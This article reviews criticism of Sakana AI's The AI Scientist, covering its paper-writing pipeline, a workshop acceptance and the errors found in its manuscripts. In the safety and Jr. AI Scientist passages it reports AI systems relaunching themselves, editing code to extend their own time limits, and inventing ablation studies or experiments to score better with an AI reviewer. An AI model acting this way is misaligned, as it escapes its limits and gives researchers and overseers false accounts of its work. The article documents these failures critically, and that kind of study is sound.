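# Criticism of the quality and risks of research papers written by Sakana AI's The AI Scientist

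## The AI Scientist and the coverage of March and April 2026

The AI Scientist is a software system that produces research papers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. It generates an idea, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and then generates a review of it. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. It uses existing language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team wrote the software that prompts these models at each step and runs the code they write.

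The team released a first version in August 2024 and a second in April 2025. One manuscript from the second version passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025, and on 25 March 2026 the journal *Nature* published the team's article about the system. Much of the press coverage over the next three weeks criticized the system's papers and raised concerns about what might happen to science if many people used systems like it.

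### How the system produces a paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the first version. A person first supplies a template containing a small working experiment in code, a blank paper in conference format, and code for drawing graphs. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes.

In the first phase, a language model proposes ideas for changing or extending that experiment. It works with a list of its earlier ideas so that new ones differ from them. For each idea, it writes a description and an experiment plan, and scores the idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that look too similar to published work.

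Next, Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, lists the experiments, edits the template and runs the code. If a run crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment it writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next one, for up to five rounds.

Aider fills in the blank paper section by section from the notes and graphs. The system searches Semantic Scholar for related work to cite, in up to 20 rounds. A last pass removes repetition.

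The final phase is the Automated Reviewer. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o reads the paper's text but not its figures, following the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It scores the paper, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system collects five reviews, which the model merges into one decision. Each review costs between 25 and 50 cents, and the team estimates that the Automated Reviewer's accuracy is close to that of human reviewers.

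One paper that Lu and colleagues examine in detail, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", shows how the phases fit together. It concerns diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The system proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, with a learned weighting between them. It rated its own idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. It then rewrote the code, tested the change on four sets of two-dimensional points (one in the shape of a dinosaur) and produced an 11-page paper. The Automated Reviewer rejected the paper with a score of 5; accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works.

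Many of The AI Scientist's ideas never become completed papers. In the diffusion experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with 51 ideas, classified 49 as novel and completed 38 papers. GPT-4o also started with 51 ideas and completed 16 papers.

### Two versions and two prices

The first version took a lot of human effort because someone had to write a template for each new topic, and its research stayed close to the code in that template. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the templates. Their version starts from a broad topic, such as the theme of a workshop, searches the literature while forming ideas, and writes its own starting code. Where it can, it downloads public datasets from Hugging Face, an online library of models and data.

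The template-based version runs experiments in sequence, each building on the one before. The template-free version replaced this with tree search, which tries many variants and continues from the promising ones. Each variant consists of a plan, a program, the results of running it and the graphs. If the program crashes, or if a model that can interpret images detects problems in the graphs, the system marks the variant as buggy. It then develops several variants in parallel, repairing some of the buggy ones and improving the best of the rest. A language model chooses the best using performance figures, how training progressed and the graphs.

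This search runs through four stages: a basic prototype, tuning of its settings, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove parts of a method one at a time to see how much each contributes. The best variant from one stage becomes the starting point of the next. At the end of a stage, the system repeats the chosen experiment with different random starting values so the paper can report an average and a spread.

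The press reported two prices because there are two versions of the system. In *AI researchers are coming*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Sachs (2026) reported a cost of $6 to $15 and a time of 3.5 hours per paper, compared with at least 20 hours for a student. Those figures come from an independent team's test of the 2024 version. The cost is consistent with the $10 to $15 that Lu and colleagues calculated by dividing their total spending by the number of completed papers. The average differed widely between models. In the diffusion experiments, Claude's 38 papers cost about $250, or less than $7 each, while GPT-4o's 16 cost about $300, or nearly $19 each, because so many of its attempts failed before producing a paper.

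The higher price comes from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at UBC and a senior member of the team. He estimated in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that the system wrote its workshop paper for around $140, within 15 hours. Yamada and colleagues set a 15-hour limit for each run and report that some papers took only several hours.

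Tree search is the most likely reason for the increase. The template-based version runs at most five rounds of experiments on a small piece of code, while the template-free version's settings allow 21 variants in the first stage and 12 in each of the other three. Model fees alone do not seem to add up to $140. A guide to the software, hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, puts them at $15 to $20 for the experiments, about $5 for the write-up and a few dollars for the ideas. Clune's estimate may therefore include processor rental or more than one run, but Scientific American gives no breakdown.

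Both prices understate the cost of an accepted paper. For the workshop, Yamada and colleagues had the system generate about 40 ideas, chose three, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The discarded runs also cost money, and several researchers spent time choosing the ideas and manuscripts.

### Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while those in many other sciences rely on journals. A few other researchers in the field anonymously read each submitted manuscript, score it and write comments. The authors can usually respond in a rebuttal. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

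A paper at the main conference counts as a full publication. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside it, each on a single theme, where people present early or exploratory work in shorter papers. They have their own reviewers and accept papers more readily. Yamada and colleagues give typical acceptance rates of 60 to 80% for workshops and 20 to 30% for the main track of the leading conferences.

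Three manuscripts by The AI Scientist were among the 43 submissions to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which collects negative and unexpected results. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three passed review, with an average score of 6.33 out of 10.

### The *Nature* article and the workshop manuscript

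Human researchers wrote the *Nature* article, which describes the system and the team's experiments with it, although the coverage can easily give the impression that *Nature* published a paper written by an AI. The manuscript that the system wrote is a separate and much smaller piece of work. It uses simple arithmetic expressions to test whether an extra penalty during training helps a neural network cope with new combinations of familiar parts, and reports that the penalty brought no significant improvement.

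The team withdrew that manuscript before publication. Before submitting anything, they had agreed with the workshop's organisers and the ICLR leadership to withdraw any AI-generated paper that reviewers accepted. Yamada and colleagues said they did this because the research community had not yet decided whether such work belongs in the literature. They reprinted the manuscript, with their own criticisms, in an appendix to their report.

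Some outlets treated the two papers as one. The technology site Stuff reported that a single AI Scientist paper had gone through ICLR and then appeared in *Nature*. In the version of the same article at Social Science Space, the two papers are separate. Sakana AI may have added to the confusion by using the word "publication" in the title of *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), although the team withdrew the manuscript before publication. The difference matters for judging quality because *Nature*'s reviewers assessed what humans had written about the system. The workshop's reviewers were the only outside reviewers who passed a paper written by the system.

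The workshop review was also about a year old when the coverage began. The manuscript dates from when the system wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

### The coverage in order

*Nature* published an editorial alongside the article of 25 March. Its title, which Shimabukuro (2026) gives as "AI scientists are changing research — institutions, funders and publishers must respond", states its main demand. The editorial adds that peer review had toned down the authors' original claims. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had presented "the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery" and written of the beginning of a new era. Peer review did not restrain the publicity, however. Sakana AI again wrote of the dawn of a new era when it announced the *Nature* paper, and in UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), Clune looked ahead to whole scientific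 communities of AI agents and "the next major scientific revolution".

Also on 25 March, Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with comments from researchers, released expert statements under a German heading meaning "AI-generated study accepted at workshop". Deutsche Welle reported the views of two of the experts. Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning in Tübingen, said that not all scientists would regard a paper accepted at such a workshop as properly peer-reviewed. Iryna Gurevych, a professor who works on language processing, said the greatest risk was that people would trust AI-generated results too much.

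The Deutsche Welle article, by Sachs, came out on 26 March. It focused on the concern that science might become a "monoculture", a term from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett for research narrowed to what suits AI.

The Scientific American article probably appeared between 25 and 28 March, because it refers to the *Nature* study as recent and a forum user, aakl, had quoted its headline by 28 March in *Performs its own peer review*. The article's criticism was broader than that in the other coverage. Outside researchers questioned how much the workshop result proved and whether the system's design was new, and a workshop chair for ICLR 2026 warned that AI-written papers would probably increase the strain on peer review. Clune conceded that the papers were "okay but not great". Forbes followed on 13 April.

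### What the authors had already conceded

Lu and colleagues had raised several of these points themselves in 2024. They wrote that automatically generating and submitting papers could greatly increase reviewers' workload and damage quality control, and that reviews could get worse and acquire new biases if reviewers used the Automated Reviewer. They asked for clear labels on papers and reviews largely written by AI. They also advised readers not to take the system's scientific content at face value, and to treat its papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

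Lu and colleagues also worried about safety, which the critics in March mostly did not discuss. Someone could use such a system for unethical research. With access to a robot-operated laboratory, it might create a dangerous virus or poison without anyone intending it, and on a computer it might produce malware. The system had already misbehaved on a small scale. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself repeatedly until a person had to step in. In other cases, when experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system only in a closed-off environment with restricted internet access.

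Yamada and colleagues added the concern that people might use the technology to game peer review or pad their CVs. In its 2026 announcement, Sakana AI repeated this concern and the one about overwhelmed reviewers. It also acknowledged underdeveloped ideas, weak methods, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures, and said that it watermarks all of the system's papers.

Only the worry about narrowing came mainly from outside the team, although Lu and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that the system often produced very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different language models.

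The coverage contains four main criticisms. The papers are mediocre, and the best of them has met only the lower standard of a workshop. They contain errors, including references that do not exist. If scientists hand over more of their work to systems like this, research may narrow to the questions and methods that suit AI. Because the papers are so cheap to make, there may soon be far more than peer reviewers can handle.

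## What one workshop acceptance says about paper quality

Most of the argument about the quality of The AI Scientist's papers concerns one test, the submission of three manuscripts to the ICBINB workshop in 2025. The *Nature* article *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes blind peer review as perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of the system's work.

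The reviewers did not know which of the 43 submissions were AI-generated. They gave the successful paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Those scores put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell below the threshold, and the team withdrew all three as agreed.

The top 45% is roughly 19th place out of 43 submissions. The workshop accepted about 70% of them, or about 30 papers, so this one would have ranked in the lower half of the accepted papers, ahead of about ten others.

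"Accepted" also slightly overstates what happened. Workshop organisers normally make the final decision after reading the reviews, a step called meta-review. They skipped it here because they knew the team would withdraw the paper. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, which is easy to believe given its scores.

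The rejected papers did much worse. One was about how label noise, meaning wrong answers in training data, affects the confidence of a model's predictions. Two reviewers gave it a 3, a clear rejection, and one of them wrote that the paper was unfinished, with missing references and unreadable figures. The other paper was about recognising crop pests in photographs. A reviewer found its experiments unclear and objected that it drew conclusions about real farms without testing on any.

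### The odds of one acceptance in three

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, not how often it does so. That is a low bar at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. If each of three papers has an independent 70% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. An author whose papers each had only a 20% chance would still get at least one of three accepted about 49% of the time.

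At the same base rate, the expected number of acceptances is 2.1, so one is a slightly poor result. But the same number of average submissions would get one acceptance or none 21.6% of the time, so the result does not prove that the system's papers were worse than the typical submission.

Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The standard 95% confidence interval for one success in three attempts runs from about 1% to 91%. The true uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats the papers as independent, and three papers by one system probably share weaknesses.

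The test showed that the system can produce a paper that reviewers at a real workshop will recommend, at least when people choose which papers to submit. It cannot show how often this would happen, or whether the system does better or worse than the people who submitted the other 40 papers. The papers themselves are better evidence of quality than the number accepted.

### The accepted paper

The accepted paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", tests an extra training penalty. The penalty is meant to encourage a network to represent things as combinations of parts, which should help it handle new combinations.

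The system tried this on an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, called the hidden state, at each step. As the paper describes it, the penalty is the average squared difference between consecutive hidden states, so abrupt changes increase it. The system multiplied the penalty by a weight, λ, and added the result to the ordinary training error. It then trained networks with different values of λ to work out expressions such as 3+4 and 7*2, using 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing.

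Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. Raising λ smoothed the network's representations as intended, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. Accuracy also dropped when the expressions used more kinds of operator, with or without the penalty. According to the system's paper, this sort of penalty may not be enough to help networks handle new combinations.

The original proposal included SCAN and COGS, two standard tests of this ability, as well as machine translation and a task that turns questions into formal queries, but none of these were in the paper.

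The workshop reviewers liked the topic and the clear account of a failed idea. They asked why smoother hidden states should help and pointed out that the system had tried only one main type of network on one artificial task. The team's own reviewers made similar complaints, but they also read the code and found bigger problems there.

In the code, the penalty acts on the embeddings rather than the hidden state. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol before the network processes the sequence. A symbol has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the penalty pushed the embeddings of digits and operators closer together, which if anything makes the symbols harder to tell apart. The experiment therefore did not test the method the paper describes. That is a more serious problem than unclear wording, which is mainly how the team treated it.

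A worse fault was that the test set could contain expressions from the training set. According to the paper, the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training", which is essential in a study of new combinations. But the code drew both sets at random from the same small pool and never checked for duplicates. The team repeated the draw ten times with addition and multiplication and reported that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

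Nearly all the test expressions are probably also in the training set. The code picks two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator, so with two operators there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training draws all miss a given expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so the expected overlap is about 99.8%. With four operators, it is still about 95%. The team's figure of 57% makes sense if the team counted each repeated expression only once. On average, 200 draws from a pool of 162 contain about 115 different expressions, which is about 57% of 200.

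On either figure, the paper's main conclusion is unsupported, because an accuracy of 84% on expressions the network has already seen does not show whether the penalty helps with new ones.

The system also misread one of its results. In an appendix, it described adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and wrote that accuracy was similar to the basic network's. Its graph shows 100% accuracy with attention, but when the team reran the code, the basic network scored 85%. The team then replaced the digits with numbers from 10 to 19, and accuracy fell to 56% with attention and 0% without it. This suggests the version with attention got a perfect score largely because the original task was easy.

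The paper also had smaller mistakes. It cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it, mentioned nested expressions that were not in the data, and listed some settings that differed from those in the code.

Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap or the misread graph. The reviewer who gave the 7 praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state. The code never did this, but the reviewer could hardly have known, since the paper's formula refers to the hidden state. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 chose a confidence level of 2, which on the form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

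This does not show that the system's paper was worse than the human-written ones. The team inspected the code of only its own three papers, and some of the other 40 may have had similar faults.

### How people chose the three papers

People chose which ideas, experiments and manuscripts went forward, but nobody edited the text, code or figures of the submitted papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* article that includes its supplement, gives the fullest account. The team kept one idea, one experiment and one manuscript for each submission. The table also gives the team's own scores out of 10, first by workshop standards and then by main-conference standards.

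| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Manuscripts | Team's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | 5 and 4 | Passed review |
| Label noise | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | 3 and 2 | Rejected |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3 and 2 | Rejected |

The team chose from 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 manuscripts. The 2025 report mentioned only about 40 ideas, so the selection was stricter than it first appeared.

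At the first stage, people checked whether an idea suited the workshop and whether current models could carry it out. At the second stage, they dropped experiments if the code failed, if the design did not match the hypothesis, or if the early stages produced no working result. At the third stage, they looked for question marks instead of references, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends, and manuscripts of the wrong length.

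In 2025, Yamada and colleagues wrote that they had picked the best manuscript for each idea after inspecting its "overall coherence and scientific quality", and Sakana AI said that it had submitted the three that the team thought were best. Both descriptions involve scientific judgement, whereas the criteria in the *Nature* article make the selection look almost clerical: a suitable topic, working code that implements the idea, and correct formatting.

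The judgement was not very reliable. The label-noise paper still had question marks where references should have been, and the accepted paper's code did not do what its text described. Judging by its own scores, the team would probably have rejected two of the three papers it sent.

For the pest paper, people also changed the prompt to ask for practical applications, picked an idea that matched a set of photographs they had found, downloaded the photographs by hand and cut the set to a tenth of its size. That paper was not accepted, so this help did not contribute to the one acceptance.

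Lu and colleagues respond to the objection about selection by arguing that, without filtering, the same papers would have existed in the same final form, along with many others, at a greater total cost. Yamada and colleagues had earlier compared the team to a professor who looks over many students' work and decides which is ready to submit.

The reply is correct about the text of the accepted paper, but the extra cost would have been considerable. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, running each of the 161 ideas once would cost about $22,500, and the successful idea took eight experiment attempts and 24 manuscripts.

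The reply also omits the effect of selection. If only one in 20 of the system's manuscripts were good enough for the workshop, a batch of 24 would still contain at least one good manuscript 71% of the time (1 − 0.95^24), and a careful reader could pick it out. So a system that usually fails could easily have produced the same acceptance. The real odds will differ because manuscripts about the same experiment resemble each other, but one hand-picked success is still weak evidence of the typical manuscript's quality.

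Someone also has to choose which manuscripts to submit. If the team had sent all 37 to the workshop, the reviewers would have had to find the good one themselves. In TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called the result "a bit misleading" because of this selection. He took the result as evidence that people and AI can be effective together, not that AI alone can advance science.

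The professor comparison has some merit, since human researchers also abandon weak projects and hold back bad drafts. That makes it fair to compare one selected AI paper with one selected human paper, but less fair to treat the AI paper as a sample of the system's unselected output.

### Which models wrote the papers

Readers of the *Nature* article could easily credit the workshop papers to newer models than the ones that wrote them. The article's methods section lists OpenAI's o3 for generating ideas and criticising code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, and OpenAI's o4-mini for reviewing. The team used a version of o3 from April 2025 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May, but Sakana AI had announced the workshop result in March.

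In their 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and GPT-4o for feedback and summaries, and say that reasoning models such as o1 revised the text. The report's search settings match those that the 2026 supplement gives for the workshop run, so models from 2024 produced the three papers. The team argues that newer models produce better papers, but neither the acceptance nor the two rejections can show whether that is true.

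### Whether a workshop on negative results suited the system

Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, told TechCrunch that ICBINB is about negative results, and that it is arguably easier to get an AI to write convincingly about a failure than about a success. Sakana AI responded to this kind of criticism when it announced the result, saying it had chosen the workshop for its broad scope and that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes.

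Sakana AI is right that negative results are valuable, but that does not answer Cook's point. When a paper reports an improvement, reviewers have something definite to check. When it reports none, the method may have a real limit, or the author may have made a mistake that hid the benefit. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know that the author implemented the method properly and that the test could have detected an effect. The accepted paper meets neither condition, because the penalty acted on the wrong part of the network and the test set was full of training examples. The negative result made these faults harder to notice, whereas a large improvement from such a simple penalty might have made reviewers suspicious.

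The system's instructions also steered it towards reporting failures. It received the workshop's theme before it generated ideas, and it wrote the manuscript using prompts written for this workshop. This may be why it described a network with a perfect score as no better than the basic one, although ordinary carelessness with graphs would also explain that.

The workshop probably helped the system, but its reviewers did turn down weak papers, and fitting the theme did not guarantee acceptance. The reviewers rejected the pest paper, which was also presented as a report of "negative and inconclusive results".

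### The verdicts

Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three accepted at a place that takes 70%. At that rate, about two of every three submissions are accepted. Schneider also said that such a student might need a whole semester to write a first accepted workshop paper, whereas the system needed at most 15 hours.

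Maria Liakata, who works on language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said the approach was "without any real novelty". That is a criticism of the system's design and doesn't bear directly on the papers, since a system's originality doesn't determine the quality of what it writes.

Sachs reported that Jakob Macke questioned the venue's status, doubting whether the workshop paper counts as properly peer-reviewed. Cook said that new workshops often rely on more junior reviewers. Cook also distinguished passing peer review from contributing knowledge to a field. For example, the accepted paper passed review, but readers can't learn from it whether the penalty helps with new combinations.

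Members of the team were nearly as critical. Clune called the papers "okay but not great". He thought some of the ideas were truly creative but said that the logic, writing and thinking did not fit together well. The team concluded that one paper was good enough for a workshop and that none was good enough for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. Robert Lange of Sakana AI was more positive and told TechCrunch that the accepted paper introduced "a new, promising method", but nothing in the paper's results suggests that the method is promising.

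The critics and the team therefore largely agree that the papers were mediocre. But the team regards a mediocre machine-written paper as an early step towards much better ones, while Schneider and Cook were judging what the test had shown.

### Two rival claims

Two other companies say their systems have also passed peer review. Intology claimed that its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings are harder to get into than a workshop, but people checked the results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers. Yamada and colleagues add that people steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures.

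Autoscience says that ICLR workshops accepted papers by its system, Carl, before The AI Scientist's paper passed review. The Sakana team says that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. It also says that the papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track with lower requirements, which accepted them even though the reviewers' average scores favoured rejection. If these descriptions, which come from a competitor, are accurate, The AI Scientist's paper is the clearest case of machine-written text passing review, while Zochi's paper reached the more demanding venue with more human help.

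## Errors, invented references and unoriginal ideas in the papers

The faults in the accepted workshop paper are typical of the system. In the supplement to their 2026 article, Yamada and colleagues list similar faults from runs of both versions, and outside researchers have found many of the same ones. The faults arise when the system chooses an idea, when it writes and runs the code, and when it writes the paper. A careful reader can spot some in the manuscript alone, but finding others requires comparing the manuscript with the code and results.

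### How the faults arise

Many of the ideas are unoriginal, partly because of how the template-based version generates them. It is prompted to propose the "next impactful and creative idea" that it can test with the code provided and no other data. Yamada and colleagues reprint the ideas from one run about grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right. A person supplied the first idea, and most of the ones the system added combine grokking with another familiar topic in machine learning, such as model size, label noise or data augmentation. These are reasonable experiments for a student, but thinking of them takes little insight. The system's own ratings do not help to identify the better ideas, because it gave every idea from the 4th to the 28th a 9 for interestingness and an 8 or 9 for novelty.

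The system often cannot program its more ambitious ideas correctly. In the 2024 paper "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", one of the network's two branches was supposed to process an enlarged version of the input. The code passed on only two of the enlarged input's dimensions, the same number as in the original, so the enlargement achieved almost nothing. The system's comparisons can also be unfair, because it struggles to control for network size and computing time. A new method may outperform the old one simply because it uses a bigger network or runs for longer.

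The team checked the same paper's main results against the experiment's records and found that they matched exactly, with correct rounding. But the system also described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure. It had no information about the hardware, so it named a plausible processor model, the V100, when the run had used H100s. Early versions invented whole tables of ablation results when they had no data for them. An explicit instruction reduced that problem, but the system still invents details such as hardware.

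A question mark in place of a reference usually means that a label in the text matches no entry in the bibliography, so the intended source may be good. The AI Scientist also cites real but unsuitable sources. Sometimes it invents a reference, which is worse because readers have no source to check the claim against.

Problems with figures and tables are mostly clerical. A wrong file path leaves a gap where a graph should be, some tables run off the page, and the same graph may appear in both the main text and the appendix. These faults are the easiest to notice and the least useful for judging whether the research is sound.

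### An independent test of the 2024 version

Joeran Beel (University of Siegen), Min-Yen Kan (National University of Singapore) and Moritz Baumgart (University of Siegen) ran the template-based version themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, did the setup and programming. They used GPT-4o as the language model and had the system research how to make recommender systems, which predict what people will like, use less energy. The system's original templates didn't cover this topic. Their own template was a small program that learns to predict film ratings from a public dataset. They supplied two seed ideas, and the system added ten.

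Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. It often cycled through the same faulty versions of a program. In the seven that ran, it changed little of the code it had received. The first round of changes made the program about 8% longer on average, and later rounds added much less.

The system wrote a manuscript of six to eight pages for each of the seven. Four manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated results, with settings or performance figures that did not match the experiments. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript had five references, and only 5 of the 34 references in all seven were from 2020 or later. The manuscripts often cited *Deep Learning*, a 2016 textbook that the template-free version of the system, which used different models,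 later cited for the LSTM.

One manuscript claimed that its method was energy-efficient. Its evidence was a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds and slightly more accurate predictions, although memory use increased. The drop is less than 1%, and a program's running time can easily vary by that much between runs. Even without opening the code, a reader could see that the manuscript did not test whether the difference was due to chance, discuss the extra memory use, or explain why a method designed to save energy should make better predictions.

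Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They thought an instructor who did not look at the code might still pass such work. The system's own reviewing component rejected all seven manuscripts but overlooked the missing sections, repeated text and flawed results.

The count of four manuscripts in seven includes results that were wrong but not hallucinated, so it does not necessarily contradict what Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024, that the system rarely hallucinates entire results. The sample is also small, and a 95% confidence interval for four in seven runs from about 18% to 90%. The papers were thin partly because the test gave the system only one dataset and one simple method. The test also used GPT-4o, which wrote weaker papers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The results are for the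 2024 system with a model from May of that year, so they cannot show how often the newer template-free version makes the same mistakes.

### Which faults remain in later systems

The *Nature* article still lists several faults in the later version: naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, a lack of methodological rigour, errors in running experiments, duplicated figures, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. These include nearly all the faults identified in the 2025 evaluation. However, the article gives no rates, and the longer list in its supplement combines faults from both versions, so readers cannot tell which faults have become rarer.

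*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this, although about a different system. The University of Tokyo group built Jr. AI Scientist on the template-free version of The AI Scientist and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for coding and writing. A person gives the system a published paper with its code, and it tries to improve on that paper's method. The group had it write six papers for each of three published ones and chose the best from each set of six. They left the text unedited and compared it with the code and results.

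None of the three papers cited a nonexistent work or used an invalid method, such as training on the test data. But some citations were irrelevant to the sentences they were attached to, and one paper described an optional step in the code that the system had not used. At least two papers drew conclusions that their graphs did not support, and, against the system's instructions, at least two described minor experiments that it had never run.

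Those imaginary experiments are hard to catch because they appear in side analyses, which readers check less closely than the main results. During development, Miyai and colleagues saw that the writing agent often made up ablation studies when an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few, and the draft then scored higher in the next review. Telling the agent not to invent data did not stop this. Giving it detailed, well-organised results to write from helped more.

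Coding errors also produced false successes during development. One task was to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The system adjusted its scores using averages over each batch of images, but each batch was either all familiar or all unfamiliar, so the averages revealed information the method should not have had. An expert in the field would recognise the mistake at once, but Miyai and colleagues expect it to persist even as coding agents improve.

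The system's design contributed a lot to its clean record on invented references. At an earlier stage, the agent sometimes listed papers with the wrong authors or added nonexistent papers to the bibliography. The group then restricted it to entries retrieved from Semantic Scholar and started each bibliography from that of the original, human-written paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a similar check in PaperRaven, a program that rejects any reference it cannot confirm in the publication databases OpenAlex or Crossref. Ordinary code can therefore block invented references whichever language model writes the paper. It is much harder to make sure that a real reference supports the sentence it follows. Jr. AI Scientist reads only the abstracts of newly found papers, which often leave out the relevant detail.

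The three papers were also the best of 18, chosen by someone who had examined the code, so the typical output was probably worse. For one topic, an AI reviewer had scored two of the omitted papers higher than the chosen one, but they contained more invented numbers and claims.

Evidence about newer models is mixed. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions by other researchers, then asked those researchers to judge the papers it produced. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher Nature Portfolio, the system caught its own fabrications and wrote a plausible literature review, but the researchers gave its papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. The remaining faults were mainly in scientific judgement. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, and as its methods failed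 it narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a larger assessment, which found integrity defects in 84% of 135 papers by nine AI agents. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review, so the Princeton system's ability to catch its own fabrications may be unusual.

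### How the novelty check passes known ideas

Before it runs an experiment, The AI Scientist checks whether anyone has already published the idea. In the template-based version, the language model has up to ten rounds to search Semantic Scholar and decide. In each round, it can write a query and read the titles and abstracts of the top ten results. Its prompt includes the instruction to be "a harsh critic for novelty", but the rule for deciding is lenient, because an idea counts as new if the model has searched enough and found no paper that overlaps significantly. A poor search can therefore make an already published idea count as new.

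The search can miss a paper, for example, if earlier researchers used different words for the same method or if the overlap lies in details that the abstract does not mention. According to the prompt, a query works best "if you are able to recall the exact name of the paper", so the check is most reliable for papers the model already knows about, although its main purpose is to find papers the model doesn't know about.

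In the 2025 evaluation, the novelty check passed all 12 ideas, including the two that the evaluators had supplied. Several were well known, such as micro-batching, which means updating a model after small groups of examples. In earlier trials, however, the system had classified a few ideas as not new. Beel and colleagues also found that the system's scores for novelty, interestingness and feasibility had no effect on what it did next.

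E-fold cross-validation, one of the supplied ideas, is the clearest case. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data. In the usual form, k-fold, a researcher divides the data into k parts and trains the model k times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Each extra part requires another round of training, so e-fold cross-validation adjusts the number of parts to save energy while keeping the estimate reliable. Other papers had already proposed e-fold cross-validation under that name, and Semantic Scholar listed them, but the system classified the idea as novel and wrote a manuscript that cited none of them.

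Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on matching keywords. Keyword matching can miss a known idea that has been given a new name, but in this case the name was identical. Either the model never searched for the obvious phrase or it disregarded the results, and both would be failures of the model's judgement more than of the search engine. The evaluators supplied the idea, so the case is not evidence of how original the system's own ideas are.

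The experiment on e-fold, a known idea that had passed as new, also went wrong. The system planned to try four values of e, from 2 to 5, but left it at 2 throughout. This fits with the system having made no changes to the code after the first round. It concluded that e-fold performed better than ordinary k-fold, but it had not rerun k-fold for comparison. According to Beel and colleagues, that result is impossible because e-fold can only save energy.

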